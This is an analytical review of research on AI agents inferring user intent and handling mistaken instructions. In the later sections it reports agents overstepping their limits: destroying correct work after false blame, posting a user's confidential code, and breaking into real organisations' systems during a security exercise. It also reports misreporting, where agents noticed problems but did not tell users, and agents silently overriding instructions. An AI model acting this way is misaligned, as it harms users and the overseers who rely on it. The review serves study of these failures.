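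Even with known goals, many beliefs can explain the same behaviour. If the system has data from only one landing attempt, the belief that all the buttons lead straight to the target can explain every move the player makes. Reddy and colleagues therefore used several tasks, and in some experiments they also assumed that the player's beliefs were fairly close to the truth.

To use this approach in the clinic, the agent would need to know whose records are whose and to have watched the manager do other jobs for reasons it already understood. If it had seen her combine the files of patients she was trying to identify, always taking a match on name and date of birth as proof, it could conclude that she believes all matches are duplicates. A new agent with only one instruction could not infer this. She might also learn from her errors while the agent is watching, so that her earlier and later actions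 reflect different beliefs. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who infers the goals of someone still learning how to achieve them. It proves guarantees for several methods but also identifies settings in which no such guarantee is possible.

Marklund and Van Roy are more optimistic about the grid. They propose that an AI should assume the person scores each clip by the formula

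score = Σ r(s, a) + V(final situation)

where r is the value she places on each step in the clip and V is her own estimate, right or wrong, of how well things will go afterwards. If two clips end in the same place, V is the same for both, so her choice depends only on r. Her choices between clips with different endings then show what she expects to happen next. Marklund and Van Roy prove that if r and V fit all her choices between clips, r correctly represents her goals even when her expectations are false.

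The proof requires that a reward function can represent her goals and that she judges every clip by the same beliefs about what will follow. She must also believe that nothing in a clip has a lasting effect on the future, which fits a robot moving around a grid better than it fits a permanent deletion. The theorem also concerns a person's choices between all possible clips, whereas the manager has given one order. Goals and beliefs can therefore be separated, but this takes many well-chosen comparisons, not just a better reading of the words.

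### Why a simple explanation isn't enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an AI can't work out what a person wants just by picking the simplest explanation of her behaviour, however much of it the AI observes. They describe a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns what she wants into behaviour. The planner includes her false beliefs and biases. Her behaviour in every situation is a policy π, so p(R) = π. The AI is given π in full and has to work out p and R.

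Their first result is that her behaviour π is compatible with any goal R, because a planner can ignore the goal and output π regardless. Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out all the silly ones, because some of them are very simple. One is that she wants nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that she is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what she does at each moment.

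Choosing the simplest explanation of someone's behavior also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Suppose a person's goal R and planner p produce behavior π. The planner −p does for any goal what p would do for the opposite goal, so (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. The manager may be competent and want her patients to be well, or she may want them to be ill and be extremely bad at making that happen. The second description takes hardly any more computer code than the first, since it only adds two minus signs.

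Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the goal and the planner, assuming a reasonable programming language. They prove their results about silly and reversed explanations on that basis. They also conjecture that the explanation people would find sensible is more complex than the silly ones, which would make a preference for simplicity actively misleading. As support, they point to how detailed human biases are and to the long failure to find a simple theory of them.

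They also give an example in which opposite goals, combined with different beliefs, lead to the same action. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, which only four tens can beat. Bob is playing with great confidence, but Alice stays in. She may want the money and expect to win, judging by the cards. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win a large pot, and expect to lose, judging by his manner. Seeing how she plays when she knows Bob's hand would normally show which goal she has, but only to someone who already assumes a lot about how people work.

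People constantly work out what others want, and they often agree with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that these don't come from observation alone. A language model trained on human writing presumably absorbs many of them, which is why it would never infer that the manager wants her patients to be ill. But its inferences depend heavily on these assumptions, and if they are wrong about her, more observation won't necessarily correct them. Asking her what she wants doesn't completely avoid the problem either, because her answer is more behaviour, and taking it as sincere and well informed is another assumption.

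Economists have the same difficulty. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys methods from economics and machine learning for inferring what people want from what they do, and finds that in both fields many reward functions can explain the same choices. The methods can still be useful. In one case, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn which routes people like, and improved a measure of the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. In such data, a driver who avoids a bridge because she wrongly thinks it is closed will look like one who dislikes bridges. Over millions of trips, errors like hers should largely cancel out unless many drivers share them. The clinic has only one manager, so her error won't cancel out, and it affects every record she has asked the agent to delete.

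### What "wants" has to mean

These difficulties matter because the argument uses the word "wants" in both premises and works only if it means the same thing in each. Premise 1 is that a harmful command from a well-meaning principal misstates what she wants. Premise 2 is that the AI can infer what she wants. If "wants" refers to her present intention, premise 1 is false of the manager, who wants to delete every match and has asked for exactly that. If it refers to her informed preference, premise 1 is much more plausible, but premise 2 requires far more of the AI. The experiments with gems, cutlery and jokes about the gym support premise 2 only when "wants" refers to present intention.

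Paul Christiano defines an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its operator wants. In a discussion of this definition, one reader described an operator who misunderstands her own values and so wants the AI to do something harmful. An AI that helped her would apparently count as aligned. Christiano replied that he uses "want" for "some hard-to-define idealization rather than some narrow concept". The reader objected that the word ordinarily refers to what people currently think they want, so others would keep misunderstanding him. Another reader asked how he would define the idealisation, and whether it meant what the operator would want with unlimited intelligence, time and information.

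Christiano's reply reasonably describes his aim, but that aim makes DWIM harder to build. An AI that serves the manager's present intention has to find out what she has in mind, while one that serves her idealised want has to find out what she doesn't know and then judge what she would think if she knew it.

The manager already wants only the duplicates gone, so the agent can see that deleting strangers' files would defeat her purpose without imagining a wiser version of her. It can serve that purpose and use its own knowledge of the records to choose the means. This is probably the best that DWIM can do with factual mistakes, and it is a real improvement on carrying out the order. How much it helps depends on what the agent knows about the records, which it can't learn by interpreting her intention more closely.

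### "Unless I am wrong about the facts"

A defender can make the same point by arguing that every instruction may carry an implied condition, "unless I am wrong about the facts". A clerk told to shred duplicate files would stop on finding that two of them had photographs of different people, and the manager wouldn't call that disobedience. On this view, a factual mistake amounts to omitting a condition that everyone takes for granted, and intent inference can fill in omissions.

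People do seem to give and take instructions as if they carried this condition. But the condition is too broad as stated, because the manager may be wrong about how many matches there are, or how long the job will take, and still want it done. It would have to be "unless I am wrong about a fact that would change my mind". To apply that, the agent has to judge how she would react to the fact, which means relying on her informed preference again.

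The condition also protects patients only if the agent knows the relevant fact, sees that it matters and is right about it. The agent may not know the fact, because it can see names and dates of birth but not the national patient numbers, which are stored elsewhere. It may see two different blood groups and assume one is a typing error, since duplicates often contain such errors. Or it may decide that two records with different surnames and addresses, linked by an old maiden name, belong to different women, when they belong to one woman who has married and moved. In that last case the manager was right, and the agent would leave a dangerous duplicate in place by second-guessing her.

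Mistakes of this last kind could easily be common. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of the manager's next 1,000 instructions rest on a false belief whose correction would change her mind. The agent notices 12 of these, but it also wrongly suspects a mistake in 2% of the other 980, or about 20. It will then make 32 exceptions, of which only 12 are justified. When most instructions are sound, even a low rate of false alarms produces many unjustified exceptions, and each one the agent makes without telling her is an override.

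Seth Herd, who expects developers to build systems that do what people mean and check, accepts that good interpretation won't fix bad instructions. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he writes that instructions an AI follows faithfully "might be foolish, accidentally catastrophic, or deliberately malicious". He still thinks the approach may be the best realistic option for the first human-level systems, partly because it should avoid many of the literal-minded failures in genie stories. To catch mistaken instructions, he suggests having the AI predict the likely results of major requests before carrying them out. He doesn't think this would be foolproof, and he expects its usefulness to depend on how well the AI predicts.

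That seems right, and it is a significant concession from someone who favours the design. Predicting that a deletion will remove two real patients from the archive takes knowledge of the archive. An AI could be very good at predicting such effects and mediocre at understanding the manager, or the reverse. As systems become more capable, they may well improve at both and so catch more factual mistakes. But the safety would come largely from knowing more about the world than their principals do, and it would be weakest on the subjects where they don't.

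### When the AI is wrong too

None of this helps if the agent shares the manager's false belief. Even if it checked its plan against her purpose before deleting anything, it would report no problem.

Shared errors are likely because people and their AI systems often get their information from the same places. The agent may have learned from the clinic's database guide, which the manager wrote, that a name and date of birth identify a patient. If it treats the guide as separate confirmation of what she told it, it counts her error twice. An AI may also have picked up a common misconception from the same books and websites as its principal, and a second AI trained on similar text could easily agree with both of them.

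Uncertainty gives the agent some protection. Say there are 3,000 matches, and the agent thinks each one has a 99.9% chance of being a true duplicate, independently of the others. It should expect about three of the matches to be different people, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. So it should think the manager is almost certainly wrong that every match is a duplicate, even though she is almost certainly right about each one. It could act on this without knowing which patients are at risk, for example by moving the records somewhere recoverable. If it is as certain as she is, it has no such reason for caution.

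### When the purpose itself is the mistake

When a person's aim is mistaken, even an agent that has all the facts may not know what to do. Suppose the agent finds that doctors open about one in fifty of the old records each year, which the manager didn't know. Once told, she might drop the plan, keep only the records that doctors have used recently, or decide that the doctors can get copies from the hospital and go ahead. All three reactions are sensible, and her instruction gives the agent no reason to expect one over the others.

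There may be no single right answer for the agent to find. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which even the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. The manager may keep every record if she first hears about a patient whose treatment depended on an old one, but may delete some if she first hears about a data breach at another clinic. "What she would want if she knew the facts" could therefore depend on which facts she learned first and who told her.

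Someone who disagrees with a manager's order can nearly always find a broad purpose of hers that the order seems to defeat. An agent told to delete a clinic's old records, for example, might reason that the manager wants the archive to be easier to use because she wants the clinic to run well and its patients to get good care. Deleting records that doctors rely on seems to conflict with good care, so perhaps the agent should keep them. Her doctors could make the same argument against her last three budgets, but she also wanted the clinic to stay open, and she had to decide how much care to give up for that.

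## How often current AI agents follow users who are wrong

If the clinic's agent can see the records, it may be able to protect patients from the manager's factual mistake, but it could still fail in three ways. It might delete every match without noticing that, in two of the matched pairs, the records belong to different people. It might be able to explain the problem with those pairs if asked, but not use that knowledge when it carries out the order. Or it might recognise that the order is a mistake and defer to the manager anyway.

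The patients lose their records in either case, but the two failures need different fixes. An agent that doesn't notice the mistake has to check more, while one that notices but gives in has to be willing to tell the manager she is wrong. In 2026, several teams tested how often current agents fail in these ways, mostly on programming and customer service tasks.

### Requests that rest on a false belief

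Coding agents often receive flawed instructions. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, asked software experts to read 100 randomly chosen conversations between developers and coding agents. The experts judged the opening instruction complete and correct in 53 of them. Following any of the other 47 instructions literally would not have finished the job, because 24 left out something necessary, 14 included something wrong, and 9 did both.

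The agents noticed the gap and dealt with it in only 9 of the 47 conversations (19.1%). In 22, they followed the instruction as given. In the other 16, they asked a question but accepted the developer's mistaken framing. The clinic agent might similarly ask which record of each pair to delete without asking whether both belong to the same patient.

About half of the flawed instructions only left something out, so these figures don't mean that nearly half of all instructions rest on false beliefs. Ruan and colleagues don't report how well the agents did on the 23 that included an error. With only 47 cases, the true rate of noticing flaws could plausibly be from 10% to 33%. The sample also contained only conversations of more than eight turns, which may have more problems than shorter ones, since a developer whose first instruction works has less reason to keep talking.

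Ruan and colleagues illustrate a false belief with a program that stops because it can't find a package, a ready-made piece of code it needs. The user concludes that the package is missing and asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already on the computer, but the program is running in a different Python environment, a separate space with its own set of packages. Reinstalling the package as asked doesn't fix the error. An agent that considers why the user thinks the package is missing can instead check which environment the program is using and switch to the right one. The user obviously wants a working program, so the agent only has to discover that his belief is false, which it can do by inspecting the computer.

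Ruan and colleagues tested models on 390 cases, written by a language model, in which a user's request rests on a false belief. The cases cover software, teaching, personal preferences and culture. In one, a home cook who has used instant miso tries to dissolve Chinese sesame paste in boiling water the same way. InternLM accepted the plan and suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to hold the mixture together. GPT-5 corrected the cook's assumption and recommended a different way to prepare the paste.

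The main experiment compared two ways of prompting six models. In one, the model received the user's situation and request and only had to provide a solution. In separate calls, it also described the user's belief and background, but it couldn't see those answers when it wrote the solution. In the other, a single prompt told the model to work out the user's belief and background and then use them in its solution. The score was the percentage of checklist items the solution satisfied.

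GPT-5.6-Sol averaged 24.4 across the four subjects when prompted only to help, and 37.5 when prompted to infer the user's belief as well. With the same change, Qwen3.8-27B rose from 19.6 to 31.2. These were the largest gains, but the added prompt didn't always help. Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse with it on the cases about preferences. Telling GPT-5.6-Sol just to reason step by step brought its average to only 26.0, so extra thinking alone doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

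This is evidence that models can often infer part of a user's false belief without using it. The information was available to them in both conditions, and a reminder led them to use some of it in the solution. But they also missed a lot. Even when the prompt told GPT-5.6-Sol to infer what the user believed, its descriptions of the belief satisfied only about 55% of the checklist items.

However, the judging method may exaggerate the gain. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the checklists, with instructions to require that a response explicitly refute any misconception. Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the models being tested, did the marking. People who checked a sample of 300 agreed with about 83% of its marks for solutions, which is reasonable. The larger worry is that a model prompted to state the user's belief will naturally mention it, and so satisfy more of the checklist, even if its proposed fix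 is no better.

The models also had to answer from a description, without inspecting anything. When Ruan and colleagues added ten turns of earlier conversation, GPT-5.6-Sol's average rose from 37.5 to 68.4, so many of its failures probably came from a lack of evidence. An agent that had access to the clinic's archive and checked it might beat the lower scores.

Training can also help. Ruan and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, for identifying users' beliefs and solving their problems. With ten turns of conversation, its solution scores rose by 8 to 11 points in every subject, including culture, which the training cases didn't cover.

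### When users propose the wrong fix

Programmers use the term "XY problem" for a common kind of mistaken request, in which a person asks for help with their attempted solution (X) instead of their actual problem (Y). For example, someone whose engine is rattling might ask how to install a louder stereo.

In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) added bad advice to tasks from six existing tests. For most of the tests, a language model that could see the correct answer wrote a confident suggestion, beginning "I think", that was designed to lead to a wrong result. The original task, the agent's tools and the marking stayed the same, so the agent could still succeed by ignoring the suggestion. In the customer service test, a simulated customer made the suggestion during the conversation, following rules written by human experts.

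All five models did worse on nearly every test when given bad advice. The largest drop was Gemini 3.1 Pro's, from a 67.4% success rate to 36.0% on a set of command-line jobs. The table gives the percentage by which each model's score fell on the tasks it had solved without the bad advice.

| Type of task | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT 5.5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
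| Customer service | 13.6 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 38.9 | 25.2 |
| Fixing software bugs | 17.8 | 28.6 | 13.1 | 14.1 | 16.6 |
| Longer programming tasks | 21.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 | 25.7 | 35.9 |
| Command-line jobs | 25.5 | 27.4 | 25.0 | 41.0 | 50.0 |
| Expert exam questions | 24.9 | 26.9 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 21.2 |
| Research with online tools | 18.2 | 24.1 | 25.7 | 31.5 | 43.3 |

These numbers only roughly measure how often agents follow bad advice. An agent can follow a suggestion, see a test fail and recover. It can also fail for unrelated reasons, because models don't solve the same tasks every time. Gemini 3.7 Flash failed 6.5% of the longer programming tasks it had solved before, yet its overall score on that test rose slightly. Still, the advice clearly caused most of the drop in some tests. When Wu and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro exactly which suggestion to ignore, the overall drop in its customer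 service score shrank from 25.9% to 0.6%.

Wu and colleagues then had a language model search the agents' reasoning for signs of what had gone wrong. Agents that complied with a bad suggestion usually did so because they had accepted it as fact without examining it. This was the reason in 54% to 89% of such cases, depending on the model. These agents failed to notice the false belief, even though they often had the means to check it.

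Some agents mistook the user's idea for their own. One developer blamed a particular function in the code, and Gemini 3.5 Flash later described the same theory as its "gut feeling". Such claims more than doubled when the task included bad advice. An agent that loses track of where an idea came from can count the user's error twice, as can a clinic agent that relies on the manager's own database guide.

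In other cases the agents did see the problem. In customer service, the three Gemini models recognised in their reasoning that something was wrong with the request in about 92% of runs, but in 23 to 34% of those runs they never told the customer. In a smaller group of cases, agents expressed doubts but complied anyway. These made up 19% of Claude Opus 4.8's cases of compliance and 2% of GPT 5.5's. One agent reasoned that it had to follow the user's instruction even though doing so might introduce a fault.

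### Instructions to comply, and the price of resisting

The agents in these tests were free to ignore the bad suggestions. Wu and colleagues also tested two models after telling them that the user's guidance was correct and that they must not deviate from it. Gemini 3.1 Pro fixed bugs 77.2% of the time without bad advice, 68.8% with it, and 50.2% when told to follow it. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the rates were 78.0%, 70.8% and 60.6%.

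The agents still fixed more than half of the bugs, which Wu and colleagues attribute to agents running tests and correcting themselves. Some of the suggestions may also have been fairly harmless, because the model that wrote them could submit its best attempt if it found none that would make the repair fail. But an agent that is told to follow a plan and quietly replaces it with a better one has overridden its principal, even if she is glad of the result. This counts as a success in the test, which scores only the repair.

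Agents that resist bad advice might also reject some good advice, which the experiment doesn't measure. When Wu and colleagues warned agents in general terms that users may suggest the wrong solution, the fall for Gemini 3.1 Pro shrank from 46.7% to 18.3% on command-line jobs and from 25.9% to 15.0% in customer service, but it didn't shrink for bug fixing. They gave this warning only to agents that were about to receive bad advice, and most advice from users is presumably better than that. Resistance seems to add little time, since agents took about as many steps with bad advice as without it.

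The simulated customers accepted the agent's guidance if it objected. Wu and colleagues also tested customers who held on to their idea until the agent fully explained why the idea wouldn't help. Bad advice lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on airline cases from 84% to 44%, and insistence lowered it only slightly further, to 40%. Telling the agent to expect insistence and defend its reasoning raised the rate to 60%.

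It isn't always obvious that an agent was wrong to give in. In one conversation, a customer wanted to change the small T-shirts in an order to purple, then said that cancelling the order would solve the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro cancelled the $2,772.44 order after the customer confirmed. This counted as a failure in the test because the customer's real goal was still the purple shirts. But the agent had seen a customer change her mind and confirm it, which people are entitled to do. The same difficulty arises with the manager who wants the old records deleted, and it doesn't show up in the scores when the real goal is fixed in advance.

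Real users also vary more than simulated ones. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, searched for simulated-user behaviour that would make an agent fail, while keeping the user's goal and the facts of the task the same. Each of the seven agents they tested scored lower in all four areas than it did with the standard user, with a median fall of 22.9 percentage points. Because they looked for the most difficult behaviour, this isn't an estimate of what happens with a typical person, but it does suggest that tests with cooperative users make agents look better than they are. Simulated users can also spoil a test by making mistakes. Xie and colleagues checked 872 conversations from an earlier set and found errors serious enough to affect the task in 28% of them.

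### When users blame work that was correct

A user can also be wrong about work the agent has already done. Suppose the clinic agent correctly kept two patients' records apart, and the manager later blames it for leaving duplicates. If the agent then merges the records, it will make the mistake it had avoided.

In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 365 tasks of this kind. In some tasks the agent inherited correct work with notes explaining it, and in others it first did the work itself. The agent was then falsely told that the work had caused a problem, but not what to change. The evidence that would settle the matter was in an outside system the agent couldn't reach, so the right response was to keep the work and ask for that evidence.

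Mao and colleagues measured damage by running a fixed set of events on the state the agent left behind, and counted a run as damaging if any event failed. In one task, an infrastructure manager blamed a fault on a website's security certificate. No replacement was available, and removing the certificate would take the site's secure connection offline. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged this and removed the certificate anyway. Three other models with the same evidence kept it and asked the certificate provider to check.

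Claude Sonnet 5 did best overall, damaging correct work in 12.5% of runs, compared with 19.7% for Claude Opus 5, 48.2% for GPT-5.6-Sol and 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. The weaker models usually accepted the blame and then made a destructive change. Qwen-3.5-9B first accepted the accusation in 95% of the runs in which it did damage. The stronger models had often cited evidence in favour of the work before they damaged it. Claude Opus 5 did this in 11.5% of all its runs, or more than half of those in which it caused damage.

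In these cases, agents saw the relevant evidence but did not act on it. It is less clear whether they were deferring to a person. The damage was greatest when the accusation came from someone in authority, which suggests deference. However, agents also accepted the accusation and made a destructive change in 39.7% of the runs in which it appeared in the project's own files. They may have treated it there as another fact about the project, although some of these tasks also included a message reporting the supposed problem.

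The software used to run a model also affected how often it did damage. Grok-4.5 damaged work in 27.3% of runs in Claude Code, Anthropic's program for running coding agents, and in 43.1% of runs in OpenCode, a rival program. It used the evidence about equally well in both, so the extra damage seems to have come from its acting more readily in OpenCode.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged whether agents had accepted the blame and whether they had used the evidence. It matched human experts in 85% and 88% of the runs they checked, respectively. The measure of damage doesn't depend on these judgements. A more serious limitation is that every accusation was false. An agent that ignored all complaints would never have damaged any work, but a clinic wouldn't want to use it because it would ignore valid complaints too.

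When Mao and colleagues told agents not to undo verified work without new evidence that they could check in the workspace, the share of damaging runs fell from 41.9% to 13.2%, averaged over two models in four programs. Software that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or the user confirmed a second time reduced the share to 11.9%. But the agent never had access to the decisive evidence in these tasks. If the accusation had been true, an agent that strictly followed the evidence rule could not have repaired the fault, however serious it was.

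### Reports of bugs that no longer exist

Sometimes a user's belief is out of date, and the agent can easily find this out. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, took ten bug reports from real software projects and fixed each bug before giving the agent the original report. A careful agent would try to reproduce the bug, find that it was gone and leave the code alone.

Four models attempted each task five times. They submitted changes anyway in 60 to 90% of runs, depending on the model. GPT-5 left the code alone most often, in 40% of runs. This is a sign that it was responding to the evidence, because in Mehta's main experiment, where the bugs were still there, it submitted a change in all 250 runs.

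This test mainly shows agents failing to notice the problem or failing to act on it, since no user was pressing them to continue. The results don't show how often each happened. The test was small and used older models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Llama 4, in one simple agent program. Mehta counted any submitted change as a mistake, whether or not it broke anything, so some may have been harmless. However, these agents had a much easier job than those in the accusation study, because they were given all the information they needed.

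Mehta also found that asking an agent to explain itself first may not help. In the main experiment, he told GPT-5 and Claude to state their understanding of the bug and their plan before editing any code. This barely changed their success rates, which went from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5 and from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude. Ruan and colleagues got much better results by asking models to infer what the user believed. Perhaps thinking about the user's beliefs is more useful than restating the problem. But part of the difference may come from the scoring, because Mehta ran the repaired code through the project's tests, while Ruan and colleagues scored written answers against a checklist.

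When GPT-5 failed, it often failed the same way on every run. On 19 of the 50 tasks in the main experiment, it submitted a change in all five runs and every one was wrong. Changes for the same task also resembled each other far more than changes for unrelated tasks did, which suggests that GPT-5 kept misreading the task in the same way. Running an agent twice and checking that its answers agree would therefore be a poor safeguard.

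Current agents can also ignore users who are right. In the 20,574 coding sessions discussed earlier, the most common complaint was that agents had broken developers' clearly stated rules. Making agents generally more obedient would probably reduce this problem but lead them to follow more mistaken instructions, while making them generally more sceptical would probably have the opposite effect.

### Higher stakes and more capable agents

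None of these percentages estimates how often agents cause harm in ordinary use. In the accusation study, every run included a false accusation. If one in 200 of a user's messages falsely blamed the agent's work, and the agent damaged the work in response to one in five of those, then about one message in 1,000 would lead to damage. The study estimates how often agents damage work after a false accusation, but not how often users make one. Its agents could also act without approval for each step, which a sensible clinic wouldn't allow for permanent deletions.

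The consequences were artificial too. Mao and colleagues included tasks about bank transfers, firewalls and quarantined malware, but mistakes did no real damage. Agents might be more careful with real patients' records, but the stakes had little effect on the agents that Ji and colleagues tested, so there isn't much reason to expect it.

More capable models may well detect more user mistakes. In the accusation study, newer models from the same company generally did less damage. MiniMax's rate fell from 60.1% to 41.7% between two versions, and Moonshot's fell from 52.2% for Kimi-K2.7-Code to 23.4% for Kimi-K3. But more capable models didn't always do less damage. Claude Opus 5 did more than Claude Sonnet 5, and GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the better models at inferring users' beliefs, damaged correct work in almost half of its runs. None of these studies tested OpenAI's newer flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

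Better perception also can't correct failures in which the agent already had the evidence. If an agent sees the two odd pairs of records and deletes them because the manager said so, seeing them sooner won't make it any safer.

Such tests are also difficult to extend to systems that know more than the people using them. Ruan, Wu, Mao and Mehta could tell when an agent had followed a mistaken user because they had built the mistake in or knew the correct answer. If an agent rejects an instruction for reasons that no person can check, these tests can't establish whether the agent or the user was wrong.

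## Why inference fails in situations the principal did not foresee

Suppose the clinic takes over a neighbouring practice, and the manager asks the agent to "clean up" the new records before the doctors start using them. For a year, she has used "clean up" to mean deleting duplicates from a folder. This time she wants the agent to correct the dates and spellings, because the other practice used a different format. She has no false beliefs about the records, and her staff would know what she meant, but the agent deletes several hundred files.

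The other practice also kept separate notes on patients who saw its counsellor, and the agent has to decide whether to merge these into the patients' main records. The manager has never heard of the notes. When the agent misread "clean up", she had a meaning in mind that it could have inferred, but she has no intention about the counselling notes, so even a perfect reading of her mind wouldn't tell the agent what to do with them.

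### When familiar cues stop working

The agent was confident about "clean up" because of its experience with her. If the phrase meant "delete the duplicates" on all 200 earlier occasions, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that it means the same next time at (200 + 1)/(200 + 2), or about 99.5%. But the rule assumes that the next occasion resembles the others, and the 200 examples can't show whether a takeover does.

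Two readings of "clean up" fit the year's history equally well. She may mean "delete the duplicates", or she may mean "make these records fit to use", which until now has only required deleting duplicates. The agent can't tell which she means until it gets records with some other problem.

A related failure in trained systems became known as goal misgeneralisation in 2022. In a well-known example, an AI learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level, so going for the coin and going to the far end were the same thing. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the AI still ran to the far end.

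### A goal as evidence about one setting

In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues had already proposed a remedy for a similar problem. A designer writes a robot's goal as a reward function, a formula that scores what the robot does. Their robot treats the formula as evidence of what the designer wants, and only in the setting she had in mind when she wrote it, whereas a literal robot maximises the score. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) describes this approach as a canonical example of treating a stated goal as a partial specification or an observation of the true one.

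In the paper's example, the designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a formula that works well on maps made of dirt and grass. The robot then encounters lava in the real world. She never penalised lava because she never thought of it, so a robot that follows the formula literally may drive straight through it.

Let w be the weights she really places on each kind of terrain, and w̃ the weights she wrote down. The method assumes that she is noisily rational, and so more likely to write a formula if it produces behaviour she would value in the training setting:

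P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × w·φ̃)

Here φ̃ is a list of how much of each terrain the robot crosses, on average, when it follows her formula in training. Multiplying each amount by its true weight and adding the results gives w·φ̃, the true value of that behaviour. The number β represents how good she is at writing reward functions. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each set of true weights:

P(w | w̃) ∝ [exp(β × w·φ̃) / Z(w)] × P(w)

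P(w) is the prior, and Z(w) adds up exp(β × w·φ̃) over all the formulas she could have written. Dividing by Z(w) stops the method from favouring weights just because they give every behaviour a high score.

The training maps contain no lava, so the amount of lava in φ̃ is zero, and zero times any weight is zero. Her formula is therefore equally likely whether she hates lava, likes it or doesn't care. The robot learns nothing about her attitude to lava from the formula, even though the formula gives lava a definite score.

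However, uncertainty isn't enough to keep the robot safe. Suppose each step lowers the score by 1, and lava's true weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10. A route over one square of lava takes 4 steps, and the way round takes 8. Lava's average weight is 0, so the expected score is −4 for the short route and −8 for the long one. A robot that maximises the expected score will still cross the lava.

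Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a more cautious rule. The robot draws a sample of plausible weights, judges each route by the weights that make it look worst, and picks the route whose worst score is highest:

best route = argmax over routes of [min over w of w·φ(route)]

The short route's worst score is −14, so the robot takes the long route. In a preliminary comparison, the rule worked better when the robot applied it to each step separately, which is even more cautious because the worst weights can differ between steps.

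The same method handles a case much like "clean up". The robot has two sensors that always agree in training. Outside training, lava registers as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. If the designer's formula relies on the first sensor, a literal robot may head for the lava. The cautious robot infers that a formula relying on the second sensor would have fitted the training maps just as well, so it goes to something that registers as the target on both.

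Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured how often a simulated robot entered lava on maps that were 5% lava. Their method reliably kept the robot out when the robot could identify each terrain directly. It also worked when the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each square, none of which stood for lava. It did worse when the robot based its inference on a classifier that labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. Lava had no label of its own, so the classifier could label it as a target.

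The experiments used small grid worlds with simulated designers, and the paper acknowledges several limits. The method can't be expected to work well unless the robot's list of possible goals includes something close to the true one. It assumes that designers' errors follow a simple pattern, and systematic biases would violate that assumption. It makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones, so the robot would steer clear of an unexpected pot of gold.

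The method is further limited in handling mistaken instructions because it trusts the designer about the setting she had in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps this assumption. The method could help the agent with "clean up", because correcting dates does little harm on either reading, while deleting records does a lot of harm on one of them. But it would not have protected the two patients who shared a name and date of birth, because the manager was wrong about the records she had in mind.

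### How agents read the limits of a task

Language-model agents rarely get a formula, so they have to work out from ordinary language what a task includes and what they have permission to do. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 44 real cases in which agents exceeded their users' authorisation, and built 286 test tasks from them. In one task, a user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's confidential code in a reply there. Some tasks include a change in circumstances, such as an instruction that has expired but still seems to apply.

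The agents could always finish the job without overstepping, but nothing stopped them from overstepping. They overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, its settings and the software running it. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures such as vague instructions led to overstepping more often (23.5%) than malicious commands planted in the material did (17.6%).

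Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from cases in which agents had already overstepped, so their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one is too strong. They also don't report separate rates for expired instructions or changed circumstances, so it isn't clear how much unfamiliarity contributed. Still, the test shows that current agents often misjudge limits in realistic tasks, even when a safe way to finish is available.

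Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, got more encouraging results from the newest models. Two competing agents shared a system, and each could gain by interfering with work that the instructions had assigned to the other. Earlier models interfered in about nine out of ten episodes, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never did in 100. However, when models refused to interfere, they mostly cited the harm to the other agent, not that the work was outside their assignment. An agent that holds back for this reason might still exceed its instructions where it sees no harm.

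Sometimes the people giving the instructions don't know that a limit is needed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a setup error had left it on. The prompts also did not specify which systems were in scope. Models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

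Anthropic first explained this by saying that the models falsely believed everything they could reach was part of the exercise. After a longer investigation, which also found a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew part of that explanation. It concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards treating the internet as simulated, and that the models had been reckless in pursuing the task.

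Claude Opus 4.7 came closest to simply misreading the situation. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was in scope because it was reachable and shared the fictional company's name. The model almost never looked for evidence about whether it had permission, but it could use such evidence. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead significantly less often.

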